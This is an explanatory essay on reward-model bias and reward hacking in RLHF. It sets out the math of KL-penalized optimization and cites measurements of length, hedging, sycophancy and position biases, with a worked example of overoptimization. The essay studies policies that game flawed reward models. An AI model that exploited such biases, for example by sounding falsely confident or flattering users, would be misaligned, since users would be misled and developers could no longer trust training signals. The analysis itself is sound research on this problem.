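# Why a single reward model cannot fully eliminate systematic bias and reward hacking

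## Reward models and the claim about their limits

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers use that number to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers do this because many qualities people want from a language model are easy to recognize but very hard to write down as a rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o. Nobody can look up which poem is better, but people can say which one they like more, and a network can learn to predict their answers.

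Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on scores from a reward model, a network that predicts human judgments. Its weakness is that the score only estimates the quality the designers want. Researchers call that quality the true reward and the score the proxy reward. Where the two differ, the system can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors while the true reward stays flat or falls, which is known as reward hacking. Researchers often claim that improving a single reward model cannot eliminate reward hacking, because some systematic error remains for the system to exploit however well calibrated or robust the model becomes.

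### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from human comparisons of responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training method became standard. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

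To get a network that outputs a score, the developers take a language model, remove the last layer, which produces words, and put in a small layer that produces one number. What links the numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the network gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

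where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, the formula gives about 0.73, and so the model predicts that 73 judges in 100 would choose A. A difference of 3 would make it 95 in 100, and equal scores a coin toss.

Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B, so a choice to which the model gave a lower probability shifts the network more.

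The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a score on its own doesn't measure absolute quality. The difference is the logarithm of the predicted odds that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model is calibrated when people's choices match those odds. For example, among pairs of responses scored one point apart by a calibrated model, people choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

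Reward models fitted in this way are far from perfect at predicting people's choices. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so part of the error comes from disagreement among the labelers.

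### Optimizing against the score

The system being trained is called the policy, and it can be thought of as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Before any optimization against the reward model, it is called the base policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the developer draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.3, the user sees the one that scored 1.4. This method doesn't change the base policy's weights, but it shifts the responses users see toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

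KL divergence measures how far it leans. For each response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its probability under the base policy, then average over responses from the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

$$KL = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

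which comes to about 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 6 nats for 1,000 and 10 nats for 60,000. Selection alone moves the distribution slowly.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, in many small steps, and can travel much further. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for distance. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with this reward for a response y to a prompt x:

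$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π the policy, π₀ the base policy, and β a number the developer picks. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. Training therefore maximizes the policy's expected proxy reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base policy.

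Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the scores are reliable only for responses similar to the training data. It is less clear how much the penalty helps. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping training early, and quality depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

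### Where learned reward models remain in use

For some tasks, developers no longer need a learned preference model because a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such verifiable rewards as the current standard and notes that models can be optimized against them for much longer than against preference models.

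No program can check open-ended work, such as whether a counselor's reply to a patient was right or whether a short story is good. One substitute is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model uses to check each response. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and experts apply even a good one inconsistently. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists using a shared, calibrated rubric agreed poorly about language models' replies. They also argue that learned preference models remain valuable for counseling and creative writing because these models can pick up qualities that nobody has listed. So the claim about reward models applies to a smaller share of AI training than it did in 2022. That share still includes much of what ordinary users notice, because preference training, as Lambert describes it, is largely about style and tastes that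 are hard to quantify.

### The argument

Spelled out, the case against relying on one reward model has four premises.

1. Every learned reward model has some systematic bias, that is, an error that depends on a feature of the response, such as its length or tone.
2. Optimization against the model pushes the policy toward responses with that feature.
3. Calibrating the model does not remove the bias.
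4. Robustness training, which aims to keep the model's rankings correct when responses are altered, unusual or built to fool it, does not remove the bias either.

Therefore one reward model always leaves the policy something to exploit.

The premise about bias excludes random error, which is unrelated to any feature of the response. Random error averages out, and a policy cannot learn to exploit it. Every reward model also has systematic error, partly because its training data can cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 pieces each, while InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward model must therefore score responses unlike any in its data, and that the problem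 grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

The labels also introduce errors. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but in the final evaluation they asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness because those were what the team really cared about. Even a network that predicted the training labels perfectly would have measured something slightly different from the true reward.

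Examples of measured bias in reward models are easy to find. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which human judges chose it. When the edit also shortened the summary, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time. The model's overall average had hidden a bias toward longer summaries.

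Newer models have gaps too. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs that each set a good response against one altered to win an undeserved score. The models ranked the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but every model had at least one weak category. On an attack called hedge stripping, one model got only 21% right, far worse than guessing. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identifies two further biases, one toward answers in particular positions and one for or against the writing styles of particular language models. These findings are all about particular reward models, so the premise's claim about "every" reward model has to rest on the more general argument from finite data.

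Experiments directly support the premise about optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies under a range of KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were inversely related to people's preferences. Gao and colleagues call this effect overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from the observation that quality can level off or decline past a certain KL budget.

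Calibrating a reward model can leave its ranking of responses unchanged. Doubling both scores in the earlier example raises the predicted preference for A from 73% to 88%, which may be a better or a worse prediction, but A still ranks first. Gao and colleagues recalibrated their reward models by rescaling scores in this way, and they note that it has no effect on best-of-n. However, calibration helped in a test by *InfAlign* (2024), which added the word "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the training data as a false cue, then tested the reward models on pairs where the worse response carried the word. Calibrated models kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones. Some kinds of calibration evidently do weaken some biases, so the premise is defensible only if it says that none of them removes all bias.

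The variety of errors limits robustness training. *One Bias After Another* describes a simple correction that deletes a bias's direction from the network's internal representation. It suits biases that lie along a single direction but has limited effect on others. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on a policy's known exploits, but other exploits succeeded against it.

If all four premises hold, an exploitable error exists, but it may be small, and a given policy may not reach it. A developer may, for example, stop after light optimization. The argument also rules out only two repairs, and does not cover repeated retraining or combining several reward models. The word "single" in the claim suggests that several models would avoid the problem, but that would need a separate argument.

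### Impossible, unachieved or uncertifiable

The claim that a reward model cannot fully eliminate bias and reward hacking may mean different things. The strongest reading is that elimination is impossible in principle. Lambert's book takes this view, describing overoptimization in RLHF as "fundamental and unavoidable" because the reward comes from a learned model. This reason supports the claim but does not prove it. A proof would need explicit assumptions about the data, the network and the policy, and a single reward model that ranked every reachable response correctly under those assumptions would refute the claim.

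Experiments support a more modest claim, that nobody has yet fully eliminated systematic bias and reward hacking with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) addresses biases that persist even when reward models are combined, but its own design still leaves "minor residual effects". Baldo and colleagues call it "hard, if not impossible" to train on reward models alone and avoid exploits, which falls between the modest claim and the stronger one that it cannot be done. Past failures, however many, do not show that the next design will also fail.

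Developers might also build a flawless reward model and have no way to certify it. They test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. After optimization, the policy produces different responses, called the policy-induced distribution, and a reward model that passed the audit may still make errors on these. This claim is about what anyone can know, so it could be true even if it were possible to eliminate bias and reward hacking. For a company deciding whether to release a system, it may matter as much as whether elimination is possible.

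On any of these readings, "fully eliminate" is a very high standard, because a single misranked pair within the policy's reach, among 10^470 possible responses, is enough to miss it. "Reduce enough for the use at hand" is a much lower standard, and flawed reward models have met it from early on. InstructGPT's reward models predicted labelers' choices only about 72% of the time, yet people preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of that gain came from training on written demonstrations, and optimization against the reward model added to it. The summarizing policies of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, in line with their reward model's bias. But after the researchers controlled for length, the larger policy kept about two-thirds of its advantage over a model that had only imitated human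 summaries.

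## Systematic bias as distinct from random error

Testing the first premise, that every learned reward model has some systematic bias, requires a more exact definition of bias. For a response y to a prompt x, the error is the gap between the proxy reward r and the true reward r*, with both on the same scale:

$$e(x,y) = r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$$

A reward model's error is systematic if, among responses of equal true quality, some feature of the prompt or the response helps to predict it, and random otherwise. A reward model that scores long responses half a point too high on average has a systematic bias toward length, even if it scores some of them too low.

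Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, make the same distinction for verifiers, the programs or models that mark an answer right or wrong. They add that the rate of random errors stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic errors can change because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them.

The distinction between systematic bias and random error is hard to apply to reward models because a trained model gives the same response the same score every time. Strictly speaking, then, every error depends on the response. The errors can still look random across responses, for instance if the model scores one response 0.3 too high and the next 0.2 too low, and the responses it scores too high have nothing in common.

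In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether a policy exploits one-off errors like these, using a tiny language model and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one, but the verifier's error rate was the same in both cases. Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut that to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but left it at 16% when all the problems shared one.

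This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others. Training then lowers that probability if the verifier rejects the answer on the other problems, but not if the verifier accepts it everywhere. The difference vanished when each problem had its own parameters. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and whether hacking ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate. But at every learning rate where training converged, the model ended up exploiting the widely shared error more than the one-off errors. So for a policy, a verifier's error is systematic to the extent that the same kind of response triggers it on many prompts.

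### What random error does by itself

Suppose a reward model had only random error. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the true reward X follows a normal distribution and the proxy reward is X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z. Among responses with a proxy reward of $\hat{x}$, the average true reward is

$$E[X \mid \hat{x}] = E[X] + \frac{Var(X)}{Var(X)+Var(Z)}\,(\hat{x} - E[X] - E[Z])$$

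The fraction Var(X) / Var(X + Z) is the slope of the line that best predicts the true reward X from the proxy X + Z. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance of X with the proxy is Var(X), and dividing it by the variance of the proxy gives the slope, which lies between 0 and 1. A high score is partly quality and partly luck, so the predicted true reward is a shrunken version of the proxy.

If quality and noise both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. The best of 16 responses then has a proxy reward of about 2.5 and a true reward of about 1.25 on average, while the best of 1,000 has a proxy reward of about 4.6 and a true reward of about 2.3. The second response falls further short of its score, but it is still much better than the first. Noise of this kind makes optimization less effective, but it never makes the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues saw the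 true reward fall in their experiments, and they conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise was involved.

Random error can cause overoptimization even without systematic bias, depending on how the error is distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, with heavy-tailed ones, where they don't. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the average true reward to the base policy's level, because a sufficiently extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about quality.

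To look for heavy tails in real reward models, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. They also think real errors are probably not independent of quality. On this evidence, rare, extreme errors are unlikely to explain most reward hacking, though nobody can rule them out for future reward models.

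In experiments with deliberately corrupted verifiers, systematic errors did more damage than random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts at moderate rates slowed learning but barely changed final accuracy. When the verifier accepted every response containing the word "Certainly", training stalled early. When it accepted every response containing "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the policy solved 85.6% of problems with a clean verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

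The survey also reports exceptions to the rule that random error is harmless. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30%. Random error therefore averages out in typical cases with enough training, but some policies fail before they reach that point.

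Egashira and colleagues found that when their verifier systematically rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy dropped the format, with almost no lasting harm. This result may not carry over to reward models, because they give graded scores and only the differences between those scores count. A bias against one kind of answer therefore also favors the alternatives. For example, a reward model that scores hedged answers too low favors confident ones, including confident wrong ones.

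### Where systematic bias comes from

The most obvious source of systematic bias is the people who supply the comparisons. If raters tend to pick the longer answer, the more confident one or the one that agrees with the user, a network trained to predict their choices will learn to reward those features. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes direct evidence for the last of these: an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Hiring more raters with the same tastes reduces random error but leaves the bias in place.

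Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under sustained strain, for example after reading many prompts about abuse or suicide, may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. In their example, raters make 20% of the comparisons in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then shifts by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. A pair that would have split 50–50 now splits 53–47, and a reward model that fits the data exactly scores the comforting response 0.12 points higher. Adding more raters would not reduce the shift if these rates stayed the same.

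Shared working conditions can also make raters' judgments correlated. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation leaves the 3-point shift unchanged but makes it harder to detect.

These numbers are illustrative. The strain of annotation work is a plausible source of bias, but there is no direct evidence yet that it changes preference labels. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderation, where the work is different. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time once researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

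The next source of bias would remain even if every rater were perfect, because different reward functions can explain the same comparisons equally well. Suppose each useful fact in the training data takes 50 words, so a response with four facts has 200 words. A function that gives one point per fact and a function that gives one point per 50 words would assign identical scores to every response in the data. Their training loss would also be identical, so the comparisons give no reason to prefer the right one. If a policy then writes 200 words containing a single fact, the first function gives it 1 point and the second gives it 4. Gao and colleagues describe a milder version, in which length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, and a policy that lengthens its answers raises its score without improving quality.

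This ambiguity does harm when it changes how the reward model ranks responses that the policy can write. Collecting more similar comparisons will not resolve it, because they contain the same correlation. Adding comparisons with padded responses and short, dense ones would resolve it, but someone has to think of including them.

Gaps in the data cause a related problem, and wider coverage closes only some of them. A feature may indicate quality throughout the training data but not outside it. If the responses that raters compared ran from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were better, the network may extend the trend to 2,000 words, where the data provide no evidence for it. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

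The argument that every reward model has systematic bias rests mainly on the last two of these four sources. Raters could in principle be better chosen, better paid and less tired, but no finite set of comparisons can break every tie between reward functions or cover every response a policy might produce. This is a strong reason to expect some error beyond the data, but it doesn't by itself show that the error will favor a feature the policy can find and repeat. A network's errors outside its data could also be scattered, and the work of Li and colleagues suggests that scattered errors are much less dangerous.

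### Biased relative to what?

So far we have assumed the true reward is known, but somebody has to decide what it is. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit. One answer gives the rule and the deadline for a complaint in 80 words. Another gives the same rule in 400 words, most of them general background. A rater with hundreds of comparisons to get through picks the longer answer because it looks thorough. If raters generally do this, a reward model that rewards length accurately predicts their choices.

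If the same rater had twenty minutes to check both answers, they might choose the other one. The reward model has a length bias relative to that considered judgment. The tenant's interest is a separate standard. If the law changed last month and both answers are out of date, the tenant needs a third answer, which even a careful rater without legal training wouldn't know.

The same reward model may be unbiased relative to the labels, clearly biased relative to considered judgment, and biased relative to the user's interest in a way that no rater can see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters approved of what they saw, so a model of their approval would have been correct. Gao and colleagues' own experiments leave this problem out because the labels come from a gold reward model whose scores are defined as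 the true reward.

The strength of the premise depends on the target. If the target is the labels, the raters' habits no longer count as bias, and only the ambiguity and the gaps remain. If the target is the user's interest, which is closer to what developers want from training, the premise is easier to defend because errors in the labels also count. Some length bias counts under either target. The summarization reward model of Stiennon and colleagues undervalued shorter summaries that people preferred, so it had not simply copied its length bias from human judgment.

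Even when human labels are the standard, it can be hard to tell whether the reward model or the label is wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. On 26% of the pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo judge the responses. It agreed with the humans 86% of the time on pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after training on this dataset, but only 34% of the time on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times.

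Many of these labels may be mistaken or debatable, in which case the reward model's errors would partly be the dataset's. Alternatively, two language models may be making the same mistakes, and their agreement can't show which explanation is right. Revel and colleagues also divide features into targets, which the developers meant to reward, and "spoilers", which the reward model learned to reward by accident. They count eloquence as a spoiler, and the model scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher, other things equal. That classification seems right for a dataset about harmlessness, but eloquence would be a target in a dataset about short stories.

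### Measured biases in current reward models

Questions with a known answer avoid much of this dispute. On a school mathematics problem, a careful rater and a user both want the correct solution. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, mostly on such questions. Three are from the Skywork V2 family, including one that led a standard reward-model leaderboard at the time of the tests. The other two are a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older model based on DeBERTa.

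The length test compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded correct one of about 477 words. The standard was that padding should not change how often the correct solution beats the incorrect one, not that reward models should ignore length altogether. The uncertainty test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of a correct answer and measured how much less often it won. The sycophancy test used questions the model got right unaided and added a wrong answer suggested by the user.

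| Reward model | Correct solution wins, normal length | Correct solution wins, padded | Drop when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
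| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

In the length results, the old model shows the classic bias toward long answers. It can't tell right from wrong at normal length, but it picks the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution is padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now often prefer a concise wrong solution to a padded correct one.

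Hedging hurt every model, by 23 points on average. When both answers were wrong, the hedged answer won more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, although a sensible judge would prefer the answer that admits doubt. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding sure whether or not it is right.

Sycophancy has fallen more in some models than in others. Agreeing with the user is often correct, so the figures in the table need to be compared with how often each model agrees when the user is right. The DeBERTa model agreed with right answers 60% of the time, about as often as with wrong ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with right answers 96% of the time but still agreed with wrong ones 24% of the time, so its agreement depended mostly on whether the answer was correct.

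The order of the options in a question also affected all five models. When the options were written out in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. It showed no gap on one of the other datasets. The old model favored the last option, while the newer ones mostly favored the first.

The evidence on model style is weaker. The researchers tested whether the scores of 4,800 responses rose or fell with how typical each response was of one language model rather than others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. Unlike the mathematics test, this one does not hold quality fixed, so some of the correlation could reflect one model's typical prose being slightly better.

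*HARVE* controls for more variables. Of its 1,203 pairs of good and spoiled responses, 784 are about law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the good responses in these pairs, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw while keeping the length and structure the same, and law students checked the results. The spoiled responses are on average 1% longer, so length can't explain much. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general benchmark.

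Random error alone could explain the eight models' averages on the test pairs, which range from 68% to 84%, but not all of their scores on single attacks. Purely random error favors each side equally often, so the better response should still win at least half the time. Five of the eight models scored below half on at least one attack. With roughly 70 pairs per attack in the professional part, a score of 45% might be bad luck, but one model scored 21.4% on hedge stripping, where the spoiled version drops the appropriate caveats. A score that low shows a consistent preference for the worse answer.

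The weak spots differ from model to model. Skywork's smallest model got 34% of pairs right on one kind of fake or unsupported authority, while the largest InternLM2 model got 98%. On one type of broken reasoning, six of the eight models got every pair right. These results show that there is bias for a policy to find, but not how often a policy would produce such responses, since people and GPT-5-mini designed them to mislead.

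### What would count against the premise

An unbiased reward model is easy to build for a small enough domain. The multiplication task of Li and colleagues has 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so a network that memorized the correct score for all 6,400 problem-answer pairs would have no systematic or random error. The premise that a single reward model cannot fully eliminate systematic bias therefore has to be about open-ended tasks, where nobody can list all the responses.

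The strongest evidence against the claim that a single reward model cannot fully eliminate systematic bias would be a reward model whose errors nobody can predict. Researchers could collect responses whose true reward they trust, calculate the reward model's error on each, and train a second network to predict those errors from the text. They could then test that network on new responses from many domains and from policies trained against the reward model. If its predictions were no better than guessing, the remaining error would be random as far as the test could detect. This would weaken the claim without refuting it, because a better predictor might still find a pattern.

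Passing tests for a list of known biases is more limited evidence that a reward model is unbiased. Skywork-Llama-8B would pass a test for order effects on one dataset and fail it badly on another. Anyone who tested only for a bias toward long answers would have missed the newer models' bias against padding.

A bias can also be too small to matter in a single comparison and still matter over the course of training. *One Bias After Another* estimates that the link with model style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how reward models rank responses, and 4% to 16% for particular language models. Training repeats the choice between responses millions of times with the same reward model, so even a 1% effect can add up.

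## How optimization magnifies a bias

A bias in a reward model does no harm until a policy exploits it. Optimization pushes the policy toward responses whose reward the bias inflates. For the usual objective with a KL penalty, a short derivation gives the optimal policy and the exact effect of any reward model error on it.

### The optimum is a reweighted base policy

Take a single prompt, and let training choose any probability π(y) for each response y. The objective is

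$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where r is the proxy reward, π₀ the base policy and β the weight of the KL penalty. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This would be a KL divergence times −β if the numbers π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

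$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

The objective now equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_r. Training cannot change Z, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π_r. This policy multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other response rises by a factor of 7.4 when β is 0.5, and by a factor of 22,000 when β is 0.1.

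Now let the reward model make an error N on each response, so that r = r* + N, where r* is the true reward. The exponential splits into two factors:

$$\exp(r/\beta) = \exp(r^*/\beta)\,\exp(N/\beta)$$

Training on the proxy produces the policy that the true reward would have produced, but with each response reweighted by exp(N/β), where N is the reward model's error on that response. If the reward model overrates a response by half a point, the response's weight is multiplied by 2.7 when β is 0.5 and by 148 when β is 0.1. An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt cancels when the weights are normalized by Z.

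Whether a half-point error in the reward is large depends on β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward by a constant c at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by c.

Comparison data sometimes put no limit on a reward model's bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes raters who compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding half a point to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting half a point from every refusal leaves the differences within each group unchanged, so the training loss stays the same. But it raises helpful answers by a full point relative to refusals. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, that multiplies the policy's odds of giving a helpful answer rather than a refusal by about 22,000, including on prompts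 it ought to refuse.

### Which features become more common

The same formula shows what happens to any measurable feature g of the responses, such as their length, their tone or their true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that

$$E_{\pi_r}[g] - E_{\pi_0}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\ \frac{\exp(r/\beta)}{Z}\right)$$

Optimization changes the average of g by the covariance between g and the weight w that each response receives, taken over the base policy's responses. The weights average 1 under the base policy, so the change in the average, E[gw] − E[g], equals E[gw] − E[g]E[w], which is the covariance of g and w.

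When g is the true reward, the formula implies that optimization helps as long as the heavily weighted responses tend to be good. As β shrinks, the weight concentrates on the few responses with the highest scores. A reward model can therefore score nearly all of the base policy's responses accurately and still steer a strongly optimized policy toward bad ones, if its scores for those few are wrong.

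The covariance also shows that the premise needs more careful wording, because a bias toward confident answers does not guarantee that training makes the policy more confident. If the base policy's confident answers are mostly bad, a slightly biased reward model may still score them lower on average, so that training makes them rarer. The premise can be proved as a comparison with training on the true reward at the same β. On average, the reward model overrates the responses of the policy trained on it by at least as much as it overrates those of the policy trained on the true reward. This is because the proxy-trained policy is the true-reward policy reweighted by the factor exp(N/β), and reweighting by an increasing function of N can never lower the average of N.

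*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same identity to agreement with a user's false belief. If the base policy agrees 10% of the time and the reward model gives agreement a flat bonus of half a point, other things equal, the optimal policy agrees 23% of the time when β is 0.5 and 94% when β is 0.1. If the base policy agreed only once in 10,000 responses, the optimal policy would still agree just 1.5% of the time at a β of 0.1. Optimization amplifies what the base policy already does, so the bias produces little agreement with falsehoods when the base policy almost never agrees with them.

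Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers applied best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others.

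The same reward model made the policy more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others, which a single average over all prompts would have hidden. However, the average scores are a good guide to how the policy will shift only under light optimization. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can make the policy more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

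### A worked example

A simple model with two features shows how a bias can do no visible harm at first and then ruin the policy. Each response has a quality q and a level of confidence c. Under the base policy, q and c are independent standard normal variables. Moderate confidence (c = 0) serves users best, so the true reward is q − 0.4c². The reward model measures quality correctly but also rewards higher confidence, so the proxy reward is q + 0.5c.

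Let t stand for 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimization. The optimum multiplies the base probabilities by exp(tq + 0.5tc). Multiplying a standard normal distribution by exp(az) and rescaling moves its mean from 0 to a and leaves its variance at 1. Average quality therefore rises to t and average confidence to 0.5t. The average of c² is the squared mean plus the variance, or 0.25t² + 1, which gives an average true reward of

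$$t - 0.4\,(0.25t^2 + 1) = t - 0.1t^2 - 0.4$$

The base policy's average is −0.4, so the gain is t − 0.1t². The proxy gain is t + 0.25t = 1.25t. For normal distributions that shift without changing shape, the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, which is 0.625t² here.

| t = 1/β | KL divergence (nats) | Average confidence | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gain in true reward if the bias is 0.25 |
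|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 62.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 250 | 10 | 25 | −20 | 10 |

The true reward peaks at t = 5, after 15.6 nats, and the whole gain is gone by t = 10. The proxy reward keeps rising linearly, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell that the peak has passed. Even best-of-n sampling with 60,000 responses would reach only about 10 nats, short of this peak, but reinforcement learning could go past it.

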